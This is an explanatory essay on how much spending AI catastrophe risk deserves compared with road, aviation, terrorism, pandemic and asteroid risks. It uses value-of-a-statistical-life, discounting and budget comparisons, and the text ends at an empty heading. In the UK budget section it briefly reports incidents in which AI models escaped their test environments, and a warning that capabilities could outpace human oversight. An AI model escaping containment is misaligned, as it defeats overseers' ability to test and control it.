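# How much care AI risk deserves compared with everyday hazards

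## How risks of death are measured and priced

People and governments give up time and money to lower the chance of death from car crashes, fires, disease and rare disasters. Advanced artificial intelligence may be another such hazard, but people disagree about how much care it deserves compared with the older ones. Most drivers buckle a seat belt on every trip, although their chance of dying on the road in a given year is only about one in several thousand. Nobody knows the chance of an AI catastrophe nearly that precisely. Some informed people put it far above the road risk, and others dismiss it. It is not obvious whether such a chance calls for more public spending, stricter rules for AI companies, changes in how people live, or nothing much.

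AI risk here means the risk that advanced AI kills very many people. This could happen through misuse, such as someone using an AI system to help make a biological weapon, or through loss of human control over the systems. The term excludes job losses, fraud, biased decisions and the occasional fatal accident with a self-driving car because people can already observe and count these harms, though some writers think they should come first. An everyday hazard is a common cause of death with a known frequency, such as road crashes, fires or falls.

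### Probabilities of death

Road deaths in the United States are a convenient benchmark. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration counted 41,025 in 2023 and 39,254 in 2024, and it estimates 36,640 for 2025 (*Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate*, 2026). Dividing about 41,000 deaths by 330 million people gives the average American a yearly risk of roughly 1 in 8,000, or 0.012%. The risk is nearer 1 in 9,000 on the 2025 estimate, and it may still be falling, since the 7,770 deaths in the first three months of 2026 were 4.3% fewer than a year earlier. The round figure of 1 in 8,000 is precise enough for a comparison with AI.

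A probability of death means little without a time period. A risk of 1 in 8,000 a year comes to about 0.12%, or 1 in 800, over ten years. The exact ten-year risk is one minus the product of the chances of surviving each year, but for small risks, multiplying the annual risk by ten gives almost the same answer. Multiplying overstates large risks, giving 100% over ten years for a 10% annual risk when the correct figure is 65%.

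Accident statistics are annual, but people often state AI forecasts per decade or per century, so two people who both say "one percent" may disagree by a factor of ten. For an event that would kill everyone, a 1% chance over a decade is about 0.1% a year, eight times the road risk, while a 1% chance over a century is about 0.01% a year, slightly less than the road risk.

For small risks, the micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of death, is easier to use than a percentage. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) calls it a "micro-risk" in *Mortality Risk Valuation*, its public explanation of how it puts money values on such risks. The average American's road risk is 125 micromorts a year, or about one every three days, though it varies a good deal because some people drive all day and others hardly travel. Micromorts can also measure the risk of an activity. NHTSA counted 1.08 deaths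 for every 100 million vehicle miles on American roads in 2014, so 93 miles of driving produced about one micromort, shared among the people in the car and everyone they might have hit.

Expected value is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability, and it can be used to compare a steady toll with a rare disaster. Suppose an event that would kill all 330 million Americans had a 1-in-8,000 chance of happening each year. The expected number of deaths would be 330 million divided by 8,000, or about 41,000 a year, the same as on the roads. Road deaths come at a fairly regular rate, so each year's count can be used to check the previous year's estimate. But the imagined disaster causes no deaths in 7,999 years out of 8,000, so there are no statistics from which to estimate its probability. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether the two risks should count equally in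 policy.

The benefit of a precaution depends on how much it lowers a risk. A precaution that cut the chance of universal death from 1% to 0.9% would lower each person's risk by 0.1 percentage points, or 1,000 micromorts. One that didn't lower the chance at all would have no benefit as a precaution, however large the danger.

### The value of a statistical life

Economists compare a reduction in risk with its cost by expressing both in money. They start from willingness to pay, the most that a person or a society would give up to obtain the reduction. Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year from some hazard. On average, one of them will die, though nobody can say which one. If each person would pay up to $1,000 to remove the hazard, together they would pay 10,000 × $1,000, or $10 million, to prevent one expected death. That $10 million is the value of a statistical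 life (VSL).

The VSL is willingness to pay divided by the reduction in risk, so paying $1,000 for a reduction of 0.0001 implies a VSL of $10 million. The size of the group does not affect the result. EPA's example, in which 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk, also gives $10 million. At that value, avoiding one micromort is worth $10.

Micromorts aren't sold directly, so researchers have to infer their price. Many compare wages for jobs that are alike in skill, location and comfort but differ in how often workers die. If the more dangerous of two such jobs carries an extra yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 and pays $1,000 more, workers who take it are accepting $1,000 for that risk, and the VSL is again $10 million. Real jobs differ in many ways, so researchers have to use statistics to separate the effect of danger on pay from everything else. Other researchers study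 purchases of smoke detectors, bicycle helmets and safer cars, which give some indication of what buyers will pay for a little more safety. Others use carefully structured surveys to ask people what they would pay for a stated reduction in risk.

All of these methods have weaknesses. Wage studies assume that workers know the risks and have other jobs to choose from, but a worker with few options may accept danger for very little extra pay. Survey respondents aren't spending real money, and many people have no feel for the difference between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Early estimates therefore varied widely. In its first economic guidance, in 1983, EPA reported values from $0.7 million to $12.9 million in 2001 dollars. Its later default value of $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which analysts are to update to the year of their analysis, is based on 26 studies, 21 of them on wages. The literature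 has since grown. *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, a 2026 report from the environmental economics institute Resources for the Future, cites a review by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development that compared 277 studies covering 49 countries.

People also seem to care about the kind of death and about who else benefits. EPA has found enough evidence to propose a higher value for avoiding cancer than accidents, partly because of the long illness and partly because of dread. Many studies find that people will pay more for a measure that also protects others. A VSL taken from workplace accidents may therefore understate what people would pay to avoid a dreaded, shared catastrophe, though nobody can tell from the wage data by how much.

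The US Department of Transportation (DOT) values a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with 2025 as their base year, according to the March 2026 update of its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021). DOT has used the same method since 2013, and the rise from $9.1 million for 2012 reflects higher prices and real incomes. At the current value, avoiding one micromort is worth $14.20. Freeing an average American from road risk for a year would be worth about $1,800, and preventing all 41,000 yearly road deaths would be worth about $580 billion. No measure can prevent them all, so the total is an upper limit on the possible benefit rather than a guide to how much to spend.

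The name "value of a statistical life" (VSL) has caused a lot of misunderstanding. A VSL is a price for small reductions in risk spread over many people, not for a person's life. Someone who would pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death would not agree to die for $10 million, and most people could not raise $10 million to escape certain death. EPA states that the figure does not estimate what anyone would pay to prevent a particular person's certain death, and it has proposed the plainer name "value of mortality risk reduction". EPA also applies one value to everybody, whatever their age or income, although richer people can pay more for safety.

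The method is also meant for a limited range of risk reductions. EPA has in mind regulations that lower a person's risk of death by at most about 1 in 1,000 a year. If AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the next decade, each person's yearly risk is roughly 1 in 1,000, at the top of that range. At DOT's value, removing that risk would be worth about $14,200 per person per year, a large part of many people's income. At that level, the assumption that each additional micromort has the same price starts to become less reliable. Whether the VSL can be applied to human extinction is a separate question.

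### Cost-benefit analysis and discounting

Cost-benefit analysis compares what a policy costs with the money value of its benefits, including the deaths it avoids. If a road-safety rule would prevent ten deaths a year, valued at $14.2 million each, that benefit is worth $142 million a year. The rule passes if it costs less than that, and it may pass at a higher cost if it has other benefits. When EPA tightened its standard for fine particles in the air in 2024, it estimated that the change would prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths in 2032 and bring as much as $77 in health benefits for every dollar spent, according to figures quoted by Resources for the Future.

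A policy passes a benefit-cost test if those who gain from it could compensate those who lose and still come out ahead. Nobody has to pay the compensation, and the test ignores who gains and who loses, so EPA describes the analysis as one of many inputs, along with ethics, law and feasibility. In the United States, Executive Order 12866 requires federal agencies to carry out a formal analysis for rules with an economic impact of $100 million or more. The Safe Drinking Water Act is the only environmental statute that explicitly calls for one, and the Clean Air Act forbids EPA to use one when setting air quality standards.

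Costs often come now and benefits later, so analysts apply a discount rate, the yearly percentage by which they reduce future amounts to compare them with present ones. The present value of a benefit *B* that arrives in *t* years, at a rate *r*, is *B* ÷ (1 + *r*)^*t*. A death avoided ten years from now, valued at $10 million, has a present value of $7.4 million at 3% and $5.1 million at 7%, and the proportional gap widens quickly with longer delays.

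| When the $10 million benefit arrives | At 2% | At 3% | At 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 10 years | $8.2 million | $7.4 million | $5.1 million |
| In 50 years | $3.7 million | $2.3 million | $340,000 |
| In 100 years | $1.4 million | $520,000 | $12,000 |

One argument for discounting is that money spent today could have earned a return elsewhere. Another is that people generally prefer to have good things sooner. These arguments imply different rates, so US guidance has long used two. *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, by the Environmental Data and Governance Initiative, links 7% to investment and 3% to consumption. Critics of discounting object that a death in fifty years is as bad as a death today, and that a rate suited to money should not reduce the weight given to it.

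The choice of discount rate can matter even in a routine case. In its economic analysis of a rule on gas-fired turbines, EPA (2026) valued the fuel savings from more efficient turbines over a 30-year life at $53 million to $106 million using a 3% rate, but only $21.5 million to $43 million using 7%. For AI risk, the effect of the rate depends on when the harm would occur. Moving from 3% to 7% cuts the value of a benefit ten years away by about a third, which is small compared with the disagreement over the probability itself. The same change divides the value of a benefit a century away by 45, so any argument that rests on distant generations depends heavily on the rate.

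### The rules in the United States now

The official discount rates have changed twice in three years. In 2003 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies in Circular A-4 to use both 3% and 7%. In November 2023 OMB replaced the pair with a default of 2%. It also set lower rates for the long run, falling to 1.1% for effects in 2164, as National Law Review reported. President Trump's executive order of 31 January 2025, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (White House, 2025), directed OMB to revoke the 2023 version and bring back the 2003 circular. That April, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) restored the 1992 guidance on federal programs. For regulation, 3% and 7% are again the standard rates. The economist W. Kip Viscusi, who reviewed the circular, favors reporting results at several rates, including 3%. He also warns that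 an agency cannot defend a rate in court merely by citing OMB.

EPA made a larger change in January 2026, when it announced in the turbine analysis that it was "no longer monetizing benefits" from cuts in fine particles and ozone. It still counts the tons of pollution. It said past analyses had given the public "a false sense of precision" by using single figures where the science supported only ranges. ABC News (2026) reported that EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, answered critics by saying the agency would still consider lives saved when it set pollution limits.

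Resources for the Future published a rebuttal by economists who do this kind of valuation themselves. They point out that deaths avoided through cleaner air made up most of the measured benefits of all federal regulation in recent decades, and that EPA had published confidence bounds around its estimates for years. They add that the turbine analysis gives dollar figures for costs, which are also uncertain, and covers that uncertainty in six lines. Uncertainty is a good reason to print a wide range, but leaving the benefits blank amounts in practice to counting them as zero. Outside economists have continued to estimate them. In November 2026, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimated that the health benefits lost through EPA's repeal of greenhouse gas standards for power plants were worth more than double the savings EPA had claimed.

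EPA's change covers only two pollutants. The agency's public guidance still recommends the default VSL of $7.4 million, and DOT still updates its own figure every year. But EPA's objection would apply much more strongly to pricing a reduction in AI risk, because epidemiologists have spent decades measuring the deaths that fine particles cause, while nobody has observed an AI catastrophe.

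## What governments spend on everyday hazards, rare disasters and AI risk

Governments pay for protection against disasters for which there are no death statistics. The US government searches for asteroids, although there is no record of an American dying from an impact, and it stockpiles vaccines and drugs for epidemics that may never come. Its budgets show roughly how much weight it gives to rare disasters compared with everyday hazards. The table compares federal spending with deaths, in round numbers. Most of the budget figures are for fiscal 2024, which ran from October 2023 through September 2024.

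| Hazard | Yearly federal spending | What the figure includes | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road crashes | $4.3 billion | NHTSA and federal grants for safer roads | About 40,000 Americans |
| Aircraft crashes | $1.7 billion | Safety inspection and certification by the Federal Aviation Administration, without air traffic control | About 350 Americans |
| Terrorism | $10 billion | The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) only | About 80 Americans, as an average since 1970 that includes the attacks of 2001 |
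| Pandemics | $2.8 billion | Development of vaccines and drugs, and the national stockpile | About 24,000 Americans, from rough odds |
| Asteroids | $275 million | NASA's planetary defense program (2025 request) | About 91 people worldwide, of whom 4 Americans |
| AI risk | Up to $10 million | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (fiscal 2026) | No agreed estimate |

The road figure combines about $1.2 billion for NHTSA with about $3.1 billion that the Federal Highway Administration distributes for guardrails, safer junctions and other improvements. NHTSA passes most of its money on to states for campaigns against drunk driving and similar work. The figure leaves out state and local budgets, the police, and what car buyers pay for airbags and other equipment that federal rules require. Those rules have done much to make driving safer. Charles Kahane, a NHTSA statistician, estimated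 in 2015 that vehicle safety technologies saved about 613,000 lives between 1960 and 2012. A government can greatly reduce a risk while spending little itself if it makes companies and their customers pay for the safety measures.

Nearly all of the 350 or so aviation deaths in a typical year occur in small private aircraft. Airline passengers die so rarely that one accident can account for most of a year's airline deaths, as in January 2025, when an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people.

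The terrorism row is the hardest to fill because many agencies share the work and the total depends heavily on what is counted. TSA screens passengers and bags and runs the air marshal service. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, a summary of a draft spending bill, lists $11.5 billion for the FBI, but that money pays for investigations into gangs, fraud and foreign spies as well as terrorism. In 2018 the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, put spending at $2.8 trillion for 2002 to 2017, or about $175 billion a year, a total that includes the wars in Iraq, Afghanistan and Syria.

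Marco Marani and colleagues estimated in 2021, from four centuries of epidemics, that a pandemic as severe as COVID-19 has about a 2% chance of occurring in any year. COVID-19 killed about 1.2 million Americans, and 2% of that gives the pandemic figure of 24,000 deaths a year. The asteroid figure is an average over very long periods, taken from *Defending Planet Earth*, a 2010 report by the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science. Asteroids kill nobody in almost every year, and the total comes from rare impacts that would kill millions or billions.

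Dividing each budget by the deaths gives about $110,000 per death for roads, $120,000 for pandemics, $5 million for aviation and $125 million for terrorism. For asteroids, the figure is about $3 million counting deaths worldwide and $70 million counting only American deaths.

The same calculation for AI depends on a probability that people dispute. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Others consider the danger negligible. If the chance were 1% over the decade, expected American deaths would be about 330,000 a year, and the $10 million in the table would come to $30 per expected death. For AI spending to match the $110,000 spent per road death, the chance of an AI disaster that killed every American would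 have to be as low as about 1 in 3.6 million a year.

These ratios don't measure whether the money is well spent. The table counts only the deaths that remain after existing precautions, so a program that works well pushes up its own spending per death. Spending per death is high for flying partly because decades of inspection have left so few deaths. The AI row also leaves out some relevant spending. Some of the money for vaccines and drugs would help against a pathogen designed with AI, and AI companies pay for their own safety research.

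### AI budgets in Britain and the United States

Britain spends much more than the United States on the public body that tests advanced AI. Its AI Security Institute examines the most powerful models before their release. On 23 October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million (about $161 million), according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The newspaper linked the decision to security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing.

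The £120 million belongs to a larger package, which Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) put at about £600 million. The items on Reuters' list add up to £621 million:

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Biological defense: a laboratory that uses AI to detect threats (£100 million) and countermeasures against pathogens (£65 million) | £165 million |
| Cyber defense for critical infrastructure and the wider economy | £130 million |
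| AI Security Institute | £120 million |
| Investment in British companies using AI in robotics, autonomous systems and manufacturing | £60 million |
| AI research and procurement contracts | £60 million |
| Local AI work under regional mayors | £30 million |
| Research on AI's economic impact | £23 million |
| A chip design academy | £18 million |
| A prize for AI solutions to public policy problems | £15 million |

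About two-thirds of the money is for security, and the rest is closer to industrial policy and research. Only a fifth goes to the Institute. The biological spending bears on AI risk because an engineered pandemic is one of the main ways misuse of AI could kill very many people. The same spending would also help against a natural pandemic. The cyber spending mostly protects services from disruption, which can kill people but seldom on that scale.

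Reuters doesn't say how many years its totals cover, so the £120 million can't be treated as a yearly budget. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, put the American center's $10 million at about one-eighth of the British Institute's annual budget, which implies that the Institute gets about $80 million a year. Britain has about a fifth of America's population, so it spends nearly 40 times as much per person on this kind of testing. Both sums are tiny compared with the industry's spending. Reuters noted that Anthropic alone had more than $12 billion in operating expenses last year.

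The American body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the AI Safety Institute under President Biden. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For fiscal 2026, Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement and up to $10 million on CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill*.

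*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) presents the administration's plan to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027, even though the same request would cut NIST as a whole from $1,847 million to $854 million. CAISI would test commercial AI systems for cyber, chemical and biological dangers, but it would also study Chinese models and promote the adoption of American AI abroad. Counting the full $28 million as spending on AI risk would therefore overstate the amount.

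In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would authorize $20 million a year for the center from 2027 to 2032, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. An authorization only permits spending, and Congress has to provide the money in a separate appropriations act. Obernolte thought $20 million was too little and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but he withdrew it because, he said, nobody could yet know how much the center needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favored a higher figure.

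The House appropriations bill would give NIST about $1.3 billion and the Senate bill $1.1 billion, but the Senate committee's summary lists no separate amount for CAISI. The two chambers also disagree about overall science funding, and McKenzie (2026), in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*, gave 11 December as the deadline for a decision. Even $100 million for CAISI would be little more than a third of what NASA requested for planetary defense.

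Besides its money problems, the center had no permanent director by November and had stopped publishing its research. It had also been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked staff to report to it informally. Critics fear this will let politics alter the center's findings, while others hope it will bring more prominence and funding.

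### Britain raises AI's priority without a probability

The AI Security Institute's directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November 2026, and the government published their letter the next day. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) was mainly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement. The directors thought this had come much closer in recent months. They also warned that current safety techniques have significant limitations, and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham read their conclusion to a parliamentary committee. They believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns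 AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

Burnham responded by creating a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He also promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety there. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four principles for the compact: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and use of AI for public benefit. It also mentions £500 million from the October budget and £200 million from an earlier spending review. The £500 million is less than Reuters' total, probably because the two figures cover different items.

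Neither Burnham's reported evidence nor his office's announcement included a probability of catastrophe. The British government does estimate probabilities for other hazards. In its 2023 National Risk Register, it put the chance of a pandemic within five years at between 5% and 25%, but it classed AI as a long-term "chronic" risk and gave it no score. NASA also publishes odds for individual asteroids. In February 2025 it gave the asteroid 2024 YR4 a 3.1% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, but new observations brought the figure close to zero within days. Astronomers can calculate these odds because they know the laws that govern orbits, but the Institute has no comparable model of how AI systems will behave once they help to build their successors.

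Burnham had reasons for concern besides the letter. He told the committee that AI had apparently assisted a recent cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry, and that Britain had seen more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. These attacks are real and can be counted, but they are weak evidence about the chance that AI kills very many people. A government could reasonably strengthen its cyber defenses in response even if it thought that chance was zero.

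A government can make some decisions without knowing the probability of disaster. A Cabinet committee costs little and is worth having whether the chance is 0.1% or 10%. The lack of an estimate matters more when ministers have to choose between £120 million and £1.2 billion, or decide whether to delay a profitable product. Members of Parliament had identified a similar problem twelve days earlier. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in British policy, the first being that it does not define the harms or the acceptable risks.

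### How unevenly governments already price lives

Governments have paid very different amounts to save a life from different hazards, which makes it harder to compare AI with them. In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (1995), Tammy Tengs and colleagues collected published estimates for 587 measures in the United States and converted each to a cost per year of life saved. The measures ranged from some that saved more money than they cost to others that cost more than $10 billion per year of life saved.

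The median measure cost $42,000 per life-year, in 1993 dollars, but costs varied greatly by type. The median was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for measures against injuries and $2.8 million for controls on toxic substances. Costs also differed widely between agencies, with a median of $78,000 for NHTSA's rules and $7.6 million for EPA's.

In a follow-up, Tengs and John Graham looked at 185 measures that together cost the country $21.4 billion and prevented 56,700 deaths a year. They calculated that spending the same money on the most cost-effective measures could have prevented another 60,200. That is considerably more deaths than road crashes caused each year.

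Lisa Heinzerling and Frank Ackerman, critics of cost-benefit analysis, objected that most of the environmental rules in the follow-up had never taken effect, so nobody could save money by abandoning them. A cost per life-year also leaves out the illness that controls on toxins prevent and the wildlife they protect. Tengs and colleagues discounted future life-years at 5%, which makes it look expensive to prevent cancers that take decades to develop. These are good reasons to distrust the figure of 60,000. They can also explain part of the gap between $19,000 and $2.8 million, but probably not all of it, because the gap is a factor of nearly 150.

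Aviation security allows a cleaner comparison because two measures guard against the same kind of attack. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government required airlines to strengthen cockpit doors and greatly expanded the service that puts armed marshals on flights. Mark Stewart, an engineer, and John Mueller, a political scientist, compared the two measures in 2008. They assumed that without extra security, attacks like those of 2001 would kill about 300 people a year on average, and estimated how much of that risk each measure removed.

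| | Strengthened cockpit doors | Air marshals |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | $40 million | $900 million |
| Share of the risk removed | 16.67% | 1.67% |
| Expected lives saved a year | 50 | 5 |
| Cost per life saved | $800,000 | $180 million |

Marshals are poor value because they travel on only a small share of flights and because passengers now know to fight hijackers. The percentages are judgments that nobody can check against a record of prevented hijackings. But even if marshals removed ten times as much risk as Stewart and Mueller supposed, each life saved would still cost $18 million, more than the $14.2 million at which the Department of Transportation currently values a life.

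Mueller and Stewart extended the analysis to all of domestic security in *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011). They asked how many attacks a year it would take to justify the extra spending since 2001, about $75 billion a year. For an attack like the failed car bombing in Times Square in 2010, they assumed losses of $100 million and that the extra spending reduced the risk by 45%. The expected benefit is then $45 million for each attack that would otherwise have succeeded, so the spending breaks even at 1,667 such attacks a year, or more than four a day.

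Defenders of the spending can reply that it protects against much worse attacks, perhaps with nuclear or biological weapons, and that few attacks occur because security deters them. The first reply has some force, since one attack with losses of $1 trillion would count for as much as 10,000 car bombs. The second is hard to test, because deterred attacks can't be observed. Funders of AI safety will face the same difficulty, since they may never learn whether their money prevented a catastrophe if none happens.

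### Why the prices differ

In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic described a study in which four groups ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters and college students both ranked nuclear power first, while risk experts ranked motor vehicles first and nuclear power 20th. Mistaken death counts don't fully explain the difference, because the laypeople rated nuclear power as very risky even though they estimated that it killed few people in an average year.

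Slovic and his colleagues found that two groups of qualities, dread and unfamiliarity, explained much of this. Dread is highest for hazards that seem uncontrollable, involuntary, fatal and capable of killing many people at once. Unfamiliarity is highest for hazards that are new, hard to observe, slow to show their effects and poorly understood by science. Dread mattered more for policy, since people wanted stricter regulation of the hazards they dreaded more.

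Toxic chemicals and terrorism arouse a lot of dread, which helps explain why Americans pay so much to reduce them. It is less clear whether they should. Slovic thought that the public's idea of risk included legitimate concerns that experts ignored, such as fairness and the safety of future generations. Those concerns could justify paying extra to prevent a dreaded death, as EPA has proposed for cancer. But EPA's premium was about 50%, which could not explain a price 225 times higher. Dread explains none of the difference between cockpit doors and air marshals, since both guard against the same kind of attack.

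AI seems to have nearly all the qualities Slovic listed. It is new and hard to understand, individuals can't opt out of a catastrophe, and the worst outcome would kill everyone. If dread alone determined spending, the US government would spend a lot on AI safety, but it spends little. A likely reason is that no AI disaster has yet killed large numbers of people.

Governments and citizens often act only after a disaster. Congress created the TSA about two months after the September 11 attacks. In 2013, a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured about 1,500 people. NASA's budget for finding asteroids roughly doubled to $40 million the next fiscal year, though it had already been rising. Justin Gallagher found in 2014 that the number of American households with flood insurance rises by about 9% after a flood and then gradually falls back, although a flood usually doesn't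 change the long-run risk. Voters give politicians little reason to act earlier. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that US voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for preparation, even though a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage.

The British package of October 2026 fits this pattern on a smaller scale, since it followed incidents in which AI systems escaped their test environments. If spending follows incidents, it will tend to go to the hazards those incidents reveal, which so far have mostly been in cybersecurity. A biological attack or a sudden loss of control might happen without a smaller incident first to warn governments.

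Lobbying also affects budgets. Groups with a lot to gain can organize more easily than a public whose members each gain a little. Road safety has had effective campaigners, such as Mothers Against Drunk Driving, whose founder had lost a daughter to a drunk driver. The victims of a future catastrophe can't form such a group, but AI safety does have lobbyists. In April 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other organizations asked House appropriators for more money for NIST and CAISI (ARI, 2026). They wrote mostly about American leadership and competitiveness, and only briefly about protecting the public from harm. OpenAI has also asked for more funding for CAISI. A company may sincerely want better public testing and also prefer a friendly center to a strict regulator, so its support isn't strong evidence of how much money the risk deserves.

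### Whether existing budgets can guide spending on AI

One tempting argument is that the US government should spend at least $10 billion a year on AI safety because it spends that much on transport security. The hazard addressed by transport security has killed about 80 Americans a year (see the table at the beginning of this section), while an AI catastrophe could kill everyone.

The argument works only if $10 billion is a sensible amount to spend on transport security. If Mueller and Stewart are right, much of that spending is not worth its cost. They estimate that air marshals cost $180 million for each life saved. A government that used this figure as its standard would approve AI projects at the same cost per expected life saved. The same $180 million could save 225 lives if another measure as cost-effective as cockpit doors were available. Waste in one program is a reason to reform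 it rather than match its budget elsewhere.

Existing spending can also be too low, which skews the comparison in the other direction. In 2021 the White House proposed spending $65.3 billion over seven to ten years to prepare for pandemics, or $6.5 billion to $9.3 billion a year. Congress never funded most of it. Treating the $2.8 billion in the table as the right amount for a rare disaster would mean copying a budget that the government's own planners had found inadequate.

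Even a well-chosen budget for one hazard is a poor guide to what to spend on another, because the same money may not buy the same protection. Highway engineers know roughly how many crashes a guardrail prevents and can work out where the next one should go. Nobody has comparable figures for a test of an AI model, and Obernolte withdrew his amendment because he couldn't say how much money CAISI needed to do its job. A much greater danger can justify less spending than a small one if money can do little to reduce the greater danger.

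Still, the comparison can expose inconsistency. Someone who defends air marshals because they think society should pay extra to avoid a rare and dreaded disaster can't dismiss AI risk merely because it is rare or hard to measure. They would need another reason, such as a very low estimate of the probability or doubts about whether the precautions work. But they could also become consistent by no longer supporting air marshals, so this argument doesn't settle how much to spend on reducing AI risk.

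The value of a statistical life is a better starting point than another program's budget, because using it doesn't require assuming that any existing program is the right size. To apply it to AI, an analyst has to estimate how much a particular measure would lower the chance of catastrophe. Several economists and philosophers have made such estimates, and most find that it would be worth spending far more than any government now does.

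## The view that ordinary cost-benefit analysis calls for much more spending

Some economists and philosophers think governments should spend much more on preventing an AI catastrophe for the same reason they put up guardrails, which is to save the lives of people alive now at a reasonable price. Their argument doesn't depend on a duty to future generations or on disaster being likely.

Richard Posner, a US federal judge known for applying economics to law, was a forerunner of this view. In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), he used the value of life to argue that people should be willing to pay a lot to avoid disasters that could end the human race. In one method, he divided what a government spends on preventing a catastrophe by the monetary value of the loss the catastrophe would cause. If the spending would eliminate the danger, the result is the probability of catastrophe at which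 the spending breaks even, and the government is spending too little if the actual probability is higher. Most programs remove only part of a danger, so later writers have had to estimate how large a part.

### Shulman and Thornley's calculation

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They take their probabilities for the next hundred years from the philosopher Toby Ord, who estimates 5% for full-scale nuclear war, 3% for engineered pandemics and 10% for AI. Other researchers dispute these figures. If the dangers are independent, the chance of escaping all three is 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.90, or about 83%, which leaves a 17% chance of catastrophe.

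A 17% risk over a century is about 1.85% per decade if every decade is equally dangerous. The world will have fewer than 9 billion people until 2035, so an event that kills 5 billion would kill at least five-ninths of them. If Americans face the same danger as everyone else, each has at least a 1.03% chance of dying in such an event over the decade. Some will die of other causes first, so the average is about 1%. Shulman and Thornley call this about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident, though it is eight times the road risk of 1 in 800 per decade.

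They then put together a ten-year program that the US government could pay for.

| Part of the program | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Vaccines, protective equipment and other biodefense from the Biden administration's 2023 budget | $176.4 billion |
| A national system that looks for new pathogens in waterways and wastewater | $122.4 billion |
| A larger staff and budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
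| Measures against nuclear war, such as taking missiles off high alert | Up to $10 billion |
| AI safety research and governance | Up to $10 billion |

These items add up to $319.6 billion, which Shulman and Thornley round up to $400 billion to avoid underestimating the cost. They assume the program would lower the chance of a global catastrophe during the decade by 0.1 percentage points. Each American's risk of death would then fall by about 0.055 percentage points, which across 330 million people would save 181,500 lives in expectation.

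At $7 million per life, the lowest value in the range DOT was using, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley suppose that the government pays all the costs at the start and that all the benefits arrive ten years later. Discounting at 7% a year reduces the benefit to $646 billion, or about $1.60 for each dollar spent, so the program passes the cost-benefit test. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, and their share alone, $517 billion, is more than the cost.

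Most of these choices make the program look worse. With DOT's main value at the time, $11.8 million, a 3% discount rate, and the cut of 0.5 percentage points that Shulman and Thornley actually think likely, the benefits are over 20 times the cost. This estimate also leaves out foreigners' lives and the program's protection against smaller disasters.

American medical analysts often apply a stricter test, judging a treatment by whether it costs less than $50,000 per year of healthy life. Shulman and Thornley show that if a year of life is valued at $100,000, the program's benefit is $412 billion, which barely covers the cost. At $50,000, the benefit would be about $206 billion, and the program would have to lower the risk by nearly 0.2 percentage points to break even. They reply that the $50,000 threshold dates from the mid-1990s and that nobody has updated it for inflation or higher incomes.

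The 17% affects the result less than its place in the argument suggests. The benefit Shulman and Thornley calculate comes entirely from the 0.1 percentage points of risk that the program removes, so it would be the same if the total risk over the century were 5%. The total matters mainly because it limits how much risk a program can remove.

The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the figure of 0.1 percentage points. To defend it, Shulman and Thornley imagine a huge set of worlds like ours in 2025 that differ in whatever we are uncertain about. They claim that the program would prevent a global catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of these worlds, and call this a low bar. The thought experiment makes the claim easier to picture but provides no evidence for it.

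### What the AI part would have to achieve

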